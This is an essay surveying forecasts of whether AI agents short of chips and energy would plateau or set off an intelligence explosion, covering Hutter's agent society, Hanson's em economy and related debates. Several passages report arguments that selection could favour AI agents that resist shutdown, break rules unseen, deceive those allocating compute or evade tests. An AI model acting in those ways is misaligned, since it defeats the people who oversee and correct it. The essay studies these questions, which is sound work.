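# Plateau or singularity: whether AI agents short of resources would compete with one another or set off an intelligence explosion

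## The two forecasts and how they differ

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves at an accelerating pace because AI systems do the research that improves AI, and each better system does better research. The rival forecast is a plateau, in which shortages of chips, electricity and good ideas slow or stop the rise in capability, and large numbers of AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out long tasks on their own) compete for scarce resources. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a long survey from Google DeepMind, describes both possibilities without choosing between them.

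### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the first forecast its name. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out that this argument implicitly requires the process to repeat. In Ord (2026), *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the first machine builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is a better designer than the one before.

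The definition supports the argument for only one round of improvement. For an explosion, each round must also bring a large enough gain, soon enough, to make up for the next round being harder, and somebody has to supply the parts and the power. Good estimated that simulating a whole brain would cost roughly a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He guessed that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary human ability, twice the money would buy ultraintelligence. That guess covers the cost of the first such machine, but not of later ones. He also thought an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's collection of Good quotations). The date was wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

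The philosopher David Thorstad's objection concerns the later rounds of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors. He argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that ideas get harder to find. For example, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the last tenth does not speed up, the whole gets only ten times faster. A recent survey of recursive self-improvement, *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), makes the milder point that gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration, and that checking each improvement may also take more and more resources.

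### Scarce chips and many agents

The plateau forecast starts from the compute and electricity that agents need. Compute is the computing power available to train and run AI systems, measured in arithmetic operations or in chips. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. To run it, a computer loads the weights into the memory of its chips and does arithmetic with them for every fragment of a word the model produces. A common rule of thumb is two operations per weight, so a model that uses 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion operations per fragment. An agent occupies its share of the hardware for as long as it works. The chips turn the electricity they use into heat, and cooling them takes more electricity.

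Hintze (2026) notes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that copying a weight file is exact and takes few resources, while training, storing and running a large model takes many. If 100 agents already keep a data centre's chips fully busy, its operators can quickly copy all 100 files, but they will then have either 200 agents at roughly half speed, or 100 at full speed and 100 files on a disk. Running all 200 at full speed would require more chips, chips taken from some other job, or software that does the same work with less arithmetic.

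*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that it ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. The paper also describes how competition could arise without anyone planning it. Families of models replicate when people deploy them, vary through training, and compete for compute, capital and attention. Models whose behaviour leads to more copying become more common, as in biological selection, even if none of them has the goal of being copied. A version that does the same work on slightly fewer chips can displace its rivals, and improvement then comes in small steps.

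Status-seeking, meaning spending resources only to raise one's standing, has less support. Attention, which is on Lo and Zhao's list, comes closest to it, since people deploy the AI models they notice. But selection for being noticed is much weaker than a desire for rank, which Lo and Zhao's model does not require.

### A growth law

Ord sets out the standard mathematics of a feedback loop of this kind. Let A stand for capability. Then

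dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the speed at which capability rises. The constant k sets the general pace, and the exponent p (Ord writes r) determines how much a gain in capability adds to the speed. When A doubles, the speed rises by a factor of 2^p, which is about 1.4 if p is ½, 2 if p is 1, and 4 if p is 2. Eth and Davidson derive p from research inputs in their model of an explosion on fixed hardware, but a given value of p has the same consequences however it is derived.

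The table shows how many months capability takes to reach each multiple of its starting level, assuming the first doubling takes twelve months in every case.

| Capability (start = 1) | p = ½ | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 29 | 24 | 18 |
| 8 | 53 | 36 | 21 |
| 16 | 87 | 48 | 22.5 |
| 32 | 135 | 60 | 23.25 |

With p below 1, capability keeps growing without a ceiling, but each doubling takes longer than the last. At p = 1, doublings come at even intervals, which is exponential growth. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. At p = 2, each takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months and capability reaches infinity at that date, which is a singularity in the strict sense. Genewein and colleagues note that people now use the word for any very rapid take-off, including growth that never reaches infinity.

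Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. The usual view is that the equation holds for part of the process and that something else takes over before the date when it predicts infinite capability. The equation is also smooth, while real loops move in steps, and this difference matters a great deal for Ord's result on how long each generation takes.

How far p is above 1 matters nearly as much as whether it is above 1 at all. At p = 1.1, capability becomes infinite in about fifteen years and takes 52 months to grow 32-fold, against 60 months for plain exponential growth. With ordinary measurement error, it would be hard to tell the two apart. In the model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that Thorstad criticises, by contrast, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

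It is also unclear what A measures. Thorstad points to evidence that exponential growth in compute has brought only linear gains in performance, including in chess and Go ratings. Ord observes that the Elo rating used in chess is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength. Linear growth in Elo means exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so the chess evidence is less conclusive than it first appears. Ord thinks overall measures of AI progress have the same problem. Taking the logarithm can change whether growth counts as "exponential", but it doesn't remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity.

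### The S-curve and the two kinds of plateau

Growth that begins as an exponential usually runs into something. The simplest description, the logistic equation, subtracts a term that starts out tiny:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

If A grows toward a ceiling K, it follows an S-shaped curve that looks exponential for most of its doublings. Suppose K is 1,000 and A starts at 1. When A reaches 10, its percentage growth rate is still 99% of what an unlimited exponential would give. After seven doublings, A is 128 and the rate has fallen only to 87%, but fewer than three doublings remain. At 500 the rate is half its original value, and as A nears 1,000 growth approaches zero.

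Faster-than-exponential growth can level off in the same way. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model published in 1960 extended the accelerating trend and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The 2019 United Nations projection that Thorstad cites instead has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. The example shows the risk of extending a curve, but it is little help in predicting at what point AI progress would slow, because the things that slowed human births have no obvious counterpart in software.

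"Plateau" covers two outcomes. Capability may stop rising, perhaps because silicon chips, current algorithms or the available training data have reached their limits. Or it may keep rising in small steps without accelerating. Ord attributes the second outcome to a minimum time for each cycle of the feedback loop. If each cycle adds a fixed amount of capability, growth eventually becomes linear. If each cycle instead adds a fixed percentage, growth eventually becomes exponential, which is hardly a plateau.

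Neither meaning specifies how high the ceiling is. It could be just above today's systems or many orders of magnitude higher. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least where many systems work together, because even human-level systems gain from faster hardware and greater numbers.

### Three separate questions

People who disagree about the two forecasts are often answering different questions.

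The first question is whether the feedback loop can sustain itself on fixed compute, where AI researchers get no new chips and can only find better algorithms for the ones they have. An explosion under these conditions is a software-only explosion. Thorstad's point about ideas applies strongly here. The easy discoveries run out because of the problem itself, so artificial researchers have as few left to find as human ones. His main example is Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the doublings continued only because the labour and money put into research grew enormously.

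Genewein and colleagues reply that, although the chip industry took decades to increase its researchers eighteen-fold, a company could probably run about 20 times more artificial researchers within hours by taking compute from other work, or within weeks by installing new hardware. This is a strong answer to the claim that research must slow down, but a weaker one to the question about fixed compute. A company can take chips from its other projects only until they have none left, and installing hardware means that compute is no longer fixed. After that, extra researchers have to come from algorithms that let each one run on less compute. The dispute is over whether such algorithms keep arriving fast enough.

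A second question is how fast compute and energy can grow. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year and spending on hardware about 2.5 times, for a combined gain of nearly fourfold. More efficient algorithms contribute roughly another threefold, for a total they round down to tenfold a year in "effective compute". Hardware growth depends on mines, factories, power stations and investors' willingness to keep spending. It could raise capability quickly for years without any feedback loop, or stall while the software loop kept running.

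Competition among agents might slow improvement or drive it. Good mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He was not worried, since the machine could gradually improve itself "by acquiring new equipment". Where equipment is scarce, though, acquiring it means outbidding others, and effort put into holding a position does not go into research. Hintze adds a less obvious reason for improvement to slow, which is that exact copies do not vary, so selection has no differences to act on. Selection also tends to favour more faithful copying, and language models, unlike living things, can eliminate copying errors entirely.

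Other researchers expect competition to speed up AI development. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" conditions, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" conditions, where selection arises from an open environment. According to a notice about their paper from the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, evolution could be quick because AI systems could pass on what they have learned and improve themselves by design instead of waiting for lucky mutations. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further and expect an intelligence explosion to come from huge numbers of agents that cooperate, compete and split off copies. Most of their evidence supports a narrower claim, that reasoning models get more accurate when they simulate an argument between several points of view. They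 also count human language and writing among earlier "explosions", so their use of the word doesn't imply a particular growth rate.

The outcome depends largely on how agents get more chips. If they get them by doing better AI research, competition speeds up the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. If they get them by pleasing customers or looking impressive, selection among them can be intense, but their capabilities may hardly improve.

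The answers allow more outcomes than the two forecasts describe. If the loop works on fixed compute and chips go to the agents that do the best research, capability could grow very fast among many competitors, with no single machine far ahead. If the loop fails but factories and power stations multiply, capability rises with them and levels off when they stop multiplying. If the loop fails and hardware growth stalls too, agents compete for a stock of chips that barely grows, which is the simplest version of the plateau forecast.

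An explosion may also come first and the plateau afterwards. Ord considers one such path quite plausible, in which today's exponential growth accelerates, settles into a much faster exponential, and finally flattens at some high level. Competition for compute could then be most intense after the explosion, among agents far more capable than any that exist now.

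## Hutter's society of software agents sharing fixed computing power

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave the fullest early account of many AI agents operating under a limit on compute. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he imagines a virtual world, like Second Life, whose inhabitants are scans of human minds or other programs intelligent enough to design their own successors. People often confuse a speed explosion, which is a rapid increase in compute, with an intelligence explosion, which is a rapid rise in intelligence to far beyond the human level. Hutter argues that the first could happen without the second.

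The argument for a singularity that Hutter finds most compelling comes from Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and AI systems as good as human researchers take over the research. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one year, the next takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. This is the growth law with p = 2. The process can't start unless someone can build faster computers, and Hutter thinks physics would probably stop it short of infinity.

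### Better computers and more computers

Compute can grow in two ways. In what Hutter calls an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter turns into increasingly efficient computers until it becomes "computronium", the best computer that physics allows per unit of matter. In an outward explosion, computers of fixed efficiency take up more and more matter. Both kinds of growth are currently happening in the chip industry. Manufacturers are making better chips, and their customers spend more each year, mostly to buy more chips.

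Hutter thinks an inward explosion would be interesting for people on the outside and an outward one dangerous. Outward growth would make them compete with the computers for resources. He expects them to lose and to have no option but to flee, which would work only for a while. Inward growth would end at computronium, and outward growth would end when no usable matter was left within reach, so either would finish in a plateau, though possibly a very high one. Hutter notes that turning just the Earth into computronium would change the world enough to pass for a singularity.

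A software-only explosion is neither inward nor outward, and Hutter deals with that possibility very briefly.

### A world with fixed compute

If computing power is fixed, Hutter expects a society of software agents to be much like human society, at least at first. Its members can copy objects freely and direct their own evolution, but they can't build themselves a faster computer, because anything they build inside their world runs on the same chips. They go on producing inventions, fashions and art, and their society may go through sudden upheavals or collapse. But he writes that an intelligence explosion "even with algorithmic improvements seems implausible".

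Hutter asserts this without a derivation or an estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Two remarks elsewhere in the paper could be turned into an argument for it. One is that an agent with bounded compute has bounded intelligence, however good its algorithms are. That must be right, since a computer with a fixed memory can hold only a finite number of programs, and none of them can be better than the best one. But Harris (2026) calculates in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that the number of different programs that fit in one terabyte is about 2.4 trillion digits long, and nobody knows how far today's programs are from the best of them. This limit rules out infinite intelligence, but an explosion in Hutter's sense only has to go far beyond the human level.

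Hutter also asks whether a program that gives the same answers as another, only faster, is any more intelligent. If it isn't, much of what people call algorithmic progress makes programs faster but no more intelligent. Even so, on a fixed stock of chips, a faster algorithm frees computing power for a larger model, longer reasoning or a second agent, and any of these can increase the amount of research done.

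The claim needs evidence on how much of AI's past progress came from software, which Hutter leaves open. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms bring a threefold gain each year. At that rate, a fixed stock of chips would after five years do the work of one about 240 times larger. However, researchers achieved that rate while they were getting more chips for experiments every year. Eth and Davidson model whether progress would continue without that growth.

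### Faster agents and more agents

If computing power does grow, much of the effect depends on how the virtual world uses it. Hutter first supposes that it speeds up the agents and their surroundings equally. The agents can't detect this from inside, because their clocks speed up as much as their thoughts. The only sign is that people outside, if the agents can observe them, appear to slow down. If computing power became infinite at a finite date, the agents could live through an endless future before that date without noticing anything odd.

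People outside would notice a society running a hundred times faster, because it would get through a century of research in a year. For most practical purposes that is a large rise in capability, even if none of its members has become any cleverer. Hutter argues that outsiders would soon lose track, because the agents would act too fast to follow and a society that compressed its information as far as possible would give off signals that look like random noise. This seems too strong, because in his own account compute grows when the agents send out blueprints for better computers and factories in the real world build them. Anyone near a factory could measure how good the computers were.

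Speeding up only the agents gives each one more time to think between observations, so its decisions should improve, but it gets less new information for the amount of thinking it does. For example, a research agent might think a hundred times faster but wait as long as before for each experiment. Hutter suspects that extra thought can extract only so much from a limited amount of information.

Extra computing power can also be used to run more agents at the old speed. Hutter thinks individual intelligence would then stay bounded, though a larger society may invent more per year. The society as a whole might become far more intelligent, much as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. He doubts this because he sees no clear link between the number of individuals involved in a decision and the quality of the result.

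In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) is more confident about large groups and cites Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 voters are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If 101 copies always did, their vote would be right 60% of the time, the same as a single copy. Adding agents helps more when they differ, or when they can work on separate parts of a task in parallel.

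### Whether intelligence has a ceiling

Hutter doubts that even unlimited compute would guarantee an intelligence explosion. His reason is a formal definition that he developed with Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, in which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the agent's expected reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so an environment that takes one more bit to describe counts half as much. The total can't exceed 1. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, but it would need infinite compute, so real agents can only approach that score.

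Hutter uses two games to explain the effect of an upper limit on intelligence. Tic-tac-toe has a perfect strategy that is easy to learn, so in a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, no amount of extra speed would produce an intelligence explosion. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to follow every line of play to the end and choose the best. No practical computer can do that much computation, so chess programs can keep improving without reaching perfection.

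The chess example also shows that whether intelligence explodes can depend on the scale used to measure it. If perfect play is 1 and a program's intelligence I rises steadily towards it, there is no explosion. On the scale 1/(1 − I), the same program's intelligence goes to infinity as its play becomes perfect. An improvement from 0.99 to 0.999 is less than one per cent on the first scale and tenfold on the second.

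Hutter finds the original scale more plausible. He may be right for a single game, but the scale can mislead for long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred-step task without error about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% per step it does so about 90% of the time. Hutter allows that, near the ceiling, a tiny advantage might decide which agents survive or hold power. This is the closest he comes to agents seeking standing, since a slight lead over the others would matter.

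Hutter sees no good argument that humans are near the upper limit of intelligence, though he can't rule it out. If humans are far below that limit, there is plenty of room for an intelligence explosion before it is reached.

### How scarcity selects agents

Hutter expects the virtual society to become competitive whatever its first members are like. Even if they start with many different goals, they soon use up the available compute, and agents whose goal is to acquire compute then get more of it than the others. The successful agents spread, by copying themselves or in some other way, and the rest die out. Before long the population consists mainly of agents that compete for resources. They limit their hostility only where that serves their own interest, which may be often. Hutter points out that people have largely replaced war with economic competition because modern weapons make most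 wars a loss for both sides.

Agents that seek resources need only a small growth advantage to take over a computer with fixed capacity. If 10 of the 1,000 agents that fill a computer seek resources, and their number grows 5% faster per round than the number of other agents, they will fill half the computer after about 94 rounds and 99% of it after about 188.

No agent in this example has become more capable. This kind of selection changes what the agents pursue, and it works just as well when capability is flat. Hutter still expects competition to breed more intelligent agents, because he doesn't expect compute to stay fixed. His default forecast is a society of agents on hardware that grows hyperbolically, heading for infinity at a finite date. He expects this society to move closer to a population of AIXIs as each agent gets more compute. He therefore isn't forecasting a plateau, and he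 thinks this century may see a technological explosion that deserves to be called a singularity, though he is surer of the rise in speed than of the rise in intelligence.

The step from competition to intelligence needs more support than he gives it. Hutter himself remarks that bacteria are very successful at surviving and replicating without being very intelligent. Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, studies a model in which AI systems design their successors and people decide how much compute each system's descendants get. That amount of compute is the system's fitness, f. Harris starts from a standard equation in biology:

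change in mean fitness = Var(f) / mean(f) + average change from parent to offspring

Selection supplies the variance term, which is never negative. The other term can be negative, and it may be very large when a program redesigns its successor from scratch. Harris gives the example of a single line of programs in which each designs a less fit successor, and fitness falls towards zero. He then proves that fitness concentrates at the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. Software can meet the second condition fairly easily because it can be copied exactly. But fitness here means success in obtaining compute, so if deceiving the people who hand it out adds to that success, selection favours deception along with real ability.

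### Who does the selecting

Hutter's agents acquire compute for themselves and replicate. Today companies own or rent the chips and decide which models run on them, so his argument may not apply yet. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks natural selection will operate anyway. He relies on three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI agents can differ in their goals and planning ability, developers base new systems on old ones, and they imitate successful designs.

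In Hendrycks's account, companies and armed forces under pressure from rivals select among AI agents. He argues that an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" will generally outperform one that must never break it, because it has more options. He also argues that agents that are harder to switch off will last longer. He calls the result selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. He says unprecedented economic and global coordination could prevent the competition and thwart selection.

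Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks arguments of this kind carry over too much from biology. In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler (2026) compares AI development to breeding dogs and cattle. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors on its tasks, and researchers keep the architectures and training methods that give useful results. Models don't come from a line of ancestors that all had to survive long enough to reproduce, as animals do, so Drexler sees no reason for a basic drive to survive or gather resources to appear by default. He accepts that AI systems can pursue goals, including ones they pick up from human writing in their training data.

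In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich independently reach a similar view. Replying to Hendrycks, they point out that dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions and has produced many meek and obedient breeds. They add that flying became safer as airlines competed, because passengers and regulators cared about safety.

These are good objections to inferring selfishness from selection, but they don't show that competition has little effect on AI. Drexler agrees that developers select for perceived value, and Hendrycks includes merely appearing useful among the traits that could spread. Both therefore expect systems that are very good at pleasing people, and Drexler worries most about the harm this could do. A great deal depends on what the selectors reward. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026),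 one set of market rules bred accurate agents and another bred inaccurate ones.

Drexler and Hendrycks disagree about whether competition will also favour agents with aims of their own. Drexler thinks it is enough to show that some highly capable systems can stay under human control. Hendrycks could grant that and still ask whether the companies building such systems would lose to companies building less restrained ones. Drexler's essay doesn't settle this, and Hendrycks's evidence that they would lose is mostly a general history of AI becoming less transparent as it became more capable.

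The comparison with breeding also has a weakness: farmers selected animals for traits that didn't help them escape, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which might. Müller and his co-authors make this point in a notice from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adding that imperfect control of reproduction selects most strongly for traits that evade it. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) also argue that people can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, so their tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. That's true, but an AI system, unlike a farm animal, might come to understand the tests it is given.

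The two sides partly agree about a society like Hutter's. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money would be dangerous for the reasons Hendrycks gives. But they think intelligent agents might even then plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. Hutter also describes worlds without this competition, such as one under a single powerful government that severely limits individual freedom, but he sets them aside and assumes free agents.

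Hutter's conclusion that resource-seekers would take over also depends on the assumption that they don't need anyone else. In Lo and Zhao's model, behaviour that benefits people reduces an AI system's immediate reproduction but makes people better able to support AI. Selection can then favour a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either alone.

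## Hanson's economy of copied minds

New computers for Hutter's virtual society come from factories outside it. In the economy that the economist Robin Hanson describes in *The Age of Em* (2016), copied minds do almost all the work, including building chips and factories. Hanson supposes that engineers can scan a human brain in enough detail to run a model of it on a computer. The model, which he calls an em (short for emulation), behaves like the person they scanned. Once one em has learned a job, anyone with permission and enough hardware can run a million trained copies.

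Hanson assumes that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them beyond a limited set of tweaks. Ems can be very numerous and run much faster than people, but they don't design ever smarter ems. The scenario therefore lacks the feedback loop in Good's argument and isolates the effects of copying and competition.

### How copying lowers pay

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an early version of the argument, Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who exists as software. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't care whether she has a double, but she agrees if the copy could earn enough for its life to be worth living. If wages are high enough, she agrees even if the copy must borrow to buy its own hardware. Lawyers who reason this way keep making copies until pay falls to the lowest income that one of them will accept. Most may refuse to be copied, but a few willing ones are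 enough to lower pay this far, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers could be copies of one person.

Hanson told Gizmodo that an em's pay would settle at the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training an em for the job divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete. A $1 million training bill split among a million copies adds one dollar per copy. In the book, he expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the hardware cost by the time 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs.

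An invented example shows why the supply of chips matters. Suppose 1,000 agents fill all the available chips, and each earns $10 an hour and costs $2 an hour to run. Another copy would bring in $8 an hour more than it costs, so everyone who controls an agent wants to run more copies.

If nobody can make more chips, a new copy can run only on chips that another agent gives up. The number of agents stays at 1,000 and they do the same amount of work, so there is no reason for pay to fall. People who want more copies bid against each other for chips until running an agent costs about $10 an hour, and the chips' owners collect the $8.

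If manufacturers can supply any number of chips at the old price, the number of agents grows instead. Suppose each doubling of that number lowers pay by 20%, because the first agents took the most valuable jobs. Pay then reaches $2 after a little over seven doublings.

| | Agents | Pay per hour | Running cost per hour | Total pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | 1,000 | $10 | $2 | $10,000 |
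| Chip supply fixed | 1,000 | $10 | $10 | $10,000 |
| Chip supply can grow | 148,000 | $2 | $2 | $296,000 |

Whether the supply of chips is fixed or growing, an agent ends up earning only what it costs to run. The economy doesn't grow if the supply is fixed, but total pay rises about thirtyfold if the supply grows. If it grows slowly, rents rise first, and pay falls later as new chips arrive.

### Doubling every month

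Hanson estimates the speed of an em economy partly from history. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he divides the human past into three eras of roughly steady exponential growth. The number of foragers doubled about every 250,000 years. The number of farmers doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years, 60 times as fast again. He concludes that another jump of this size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months, so his range looks too fast. It also rests on only two jumps, and Hanson concedes in the book that it is a weak clue.

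His other estimate comes from manufacturing. Some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. A printer could copy itself in a week if the other half took just as long, or in five weeks if it took ten times as long. He settles on one month for the rest of the book.

Factories can already double physical capital in weeks or months, as Hanson argues in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. The economy can't keep up with them because extra machines are of little use without extra workers, and people take many years to raise and train. If factories could make the workers too, everything would grow together. Economists call this an AK model:

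Y = AK

Y is output, K is the stock of capital, which now includes the ems, and A is output per unit of capital. If a share s of output goes into new capital and a share δ of the old capital wears out, the stock grows at the rate sA − δ. That rate doesn't fall as the stock grows. To double every month, the economy has to add new capital continuously at about 69% of the existing stock per month, after replacing what wears out.

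This is the growth law with p = 1, an exponential with a very short doubling time and no singularity in the strict sense. Hanson distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, which he considers one of thousands of imaginable feedback loops. He thinks very few loops have ever produced a large jump in growth, so anyone who expects this one to do so needs strong additional arguments. He also expects the em era to last only a year or two before something replaces it.

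He is less consistent about how much the factories contribute. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he attributes a doubling or quadrupling of growth rates to making workers quickly, which is far short of sixtyfold. The rest has to come from cheaper computers and from computers improving faster as more of the economy uses them, and he doesn't put numbers on either.

But even a much slower version of this economy would combine fierce competition with rapid growth. If it doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, while most of its workers earned little more than the cost of their hardware. Agents could compete just as fiercely for bare subsistence in an economy that hadn't grown for years, so competition alone is no evidence for a plateau.

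### Clans, speed and status

Hanson calls all the copies of one original human a clan, and he expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most of the wages. Clans reproduce by buying hardware, so a clan grows when its members or their lenders expect another copy to pay for itself. Hanson argues that ems who are reluctant to copy themselves would hold a shrinking share of the population and its wealth. Ems who copied themselves just for company would multiply for a while, but they would lose out too because the copies wouldn't earn enough. In the long run, the ems who get the best return on their copies, skills and leisure would win, and they would give up "frills" that add too little to productivity.

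Hanson expects strong differences in status among ems, mostly based on how fast their minds run. But he expects them to show off less than people do, since they are poorer and know each other better.

Running an em twice as fast costs about twice as much over a very wide range of speeds. An em that costs $2 an hour at human speed would cost $2,000 an hour at a thousand times human speed, which Hanson takes to be the typical speed. In an Overcoming Bias post on em bosses, he argues that ems who often talk to each other would choose matching speeds, and so would cluster at a few standard levels. Bosses would run faster than their subordinates, because a faster mind can coordinate more tasks and out-think the other side in a negotiation. Faster ems would tend to be richer and to win arguments, and others would look up to them. In the book, Hanson estimates that each level would be about eight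 times as fast as the one below it, and he describes the result as a class system.

Running faster is sometimes productive. A manager who runs eight times faster to coordinate eight teams may well earn back the cost of the hardware. If she does it to win an argument over the budget, she only moves money from one team to another. Her rival can also cancel the advantage by speeding up too, which could leave both paying eight times as much for the same result.

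Copying also makes some kinds of display cheaper. Hanson expects clans to pay for young members to do impressive things that many older copies can then brag about. If a clan of a million copies spends $1 million on a feat that shows how clever its members are, each copy pays $1 for a reputation they all share, while a human would have to pay the full amount. Ems might therefore put less into personal showing off and more into something like advertising.

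The philosopher Nick Bostrom is less sure that displays would last. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he considers the idea that evolution favoured some demanding human activities, such as art and humour, because they are hard-to-fake signs of ability. If future minds could prove their qualities with less effort, for example by letting a trusted party inspect them, selection would stop favouring the displays. Bostrom worries that activities people value for their own sake could then disappear.

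Ems would have unusually good ways to check one another. Hanson describes a "safe", a sealed computer where copies of two ems can share secrets and which outputs only a single yes or no. One em can use it to show another that they would agree if they both knew the same things. Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, points out on Econlib that an employer could make a few dozen copies of an em, give them strong incentives and see what they accomplish. The employer would then learn little more from a display of brilliance.

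Such tests work best for skills that show up quickly. Loyalty and judgement over many years are harder to test, especially in an agent that can recognise a test, so reputation and display could keep some value there. They could also remain useful where only the top-ranked agent gets the reward, because an inspection may show that two agents are both excellent without deciding which gets the only job.

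### Caplan's objections

Caplan expects much the same competition as Hanson but far slower growth. He reported on Econlib that the two had come to agree almost completely that intelligent machines would vastly outnumber people and earn only enough to subsist. But in his Econlib review of *The Age of Em*, he calls the forecast that the economy would double every month Hanson's "single craziest claim" and writes that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate.

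Caplan's main reason is that growth has hundreds of bottlenecks. Zoning rules alone might slow it, natural resources and good locations are limited, and people would have to do any crucial task that ems did badly. In a later Econlib post, he predicts that the world economy will never double in a year. Hanson answers in *Caplan on Age of Em* that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry. He thinks such obstacles delay the start of a new era, but a city or nation that removed them might quickly dominate the world, so somebody would eventually remove them.

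This argument is a good answer to "never" but a weaker answer to how fast the economy would grow. The AK model requires every essential input to grow together. If ems and chips could double in a month but power stations took two years, the economy would slow to the pace of the power stations, unless ems found ways to use less electricity. At that pace, it would still double more than seven times as fast as it does now. One serious bottleneck could therefore make Hanson's forecast wrong and still leave growth far faster than Caplan expects.

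Caplan also expects the creators of ems to copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life, and to keep them as slaves. Hanson replies that slavery has been uncommon even where competition was strong, and that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work. Caplan counters that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked well in fear of execution. At Hanson's invitation, Caplan checked five random pages of the book and judged them 80% wrong. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson calculates 63% from Caplan's own list of faults.

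If Caplan is right, most of what Hanson writes about em society is wrong, including much of what he says about status, because docile ems would care about pleasing their masters rather than about their rank among other ems. Hanson's argument about pay would still hold, because a slave owner also profits from making copies until the next one earns no more than it costs.

### Later models of wages and growth

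Matthew Barnett, of the research group Epoch AI, applies similar reasoning to human wages. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace human workers in every task. He starts from a standard equation for output, in which L is labour, K is capital, A is the level of technology, and a and b are positive fractions:

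Y = A·L^a·K^b

In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the output that one more worker would add, which is aA·L^(a−1)·K^b. Since a is less than 1, more labour means lower wages if nothing else changes. With illustrative values of a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, a tenfold increase in labour, counting AGI as labour, cuts wages by about 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, wages fall by only 21%. They still fall because a and b add up to 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 represents land or some other input in fixed supply. A 26% improvement in technology would offset the 21% fall.

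Barnett thinks AGI could bring such improvements quickly enough to raise wages for many years. In the long run he expects technology to approach physical limits, after which scarce land and energy push wages down. Wages could then fall as far as the cost of running an AGI, which may be well below what a person needs to live. He guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. People could still live well on dividends or public support.

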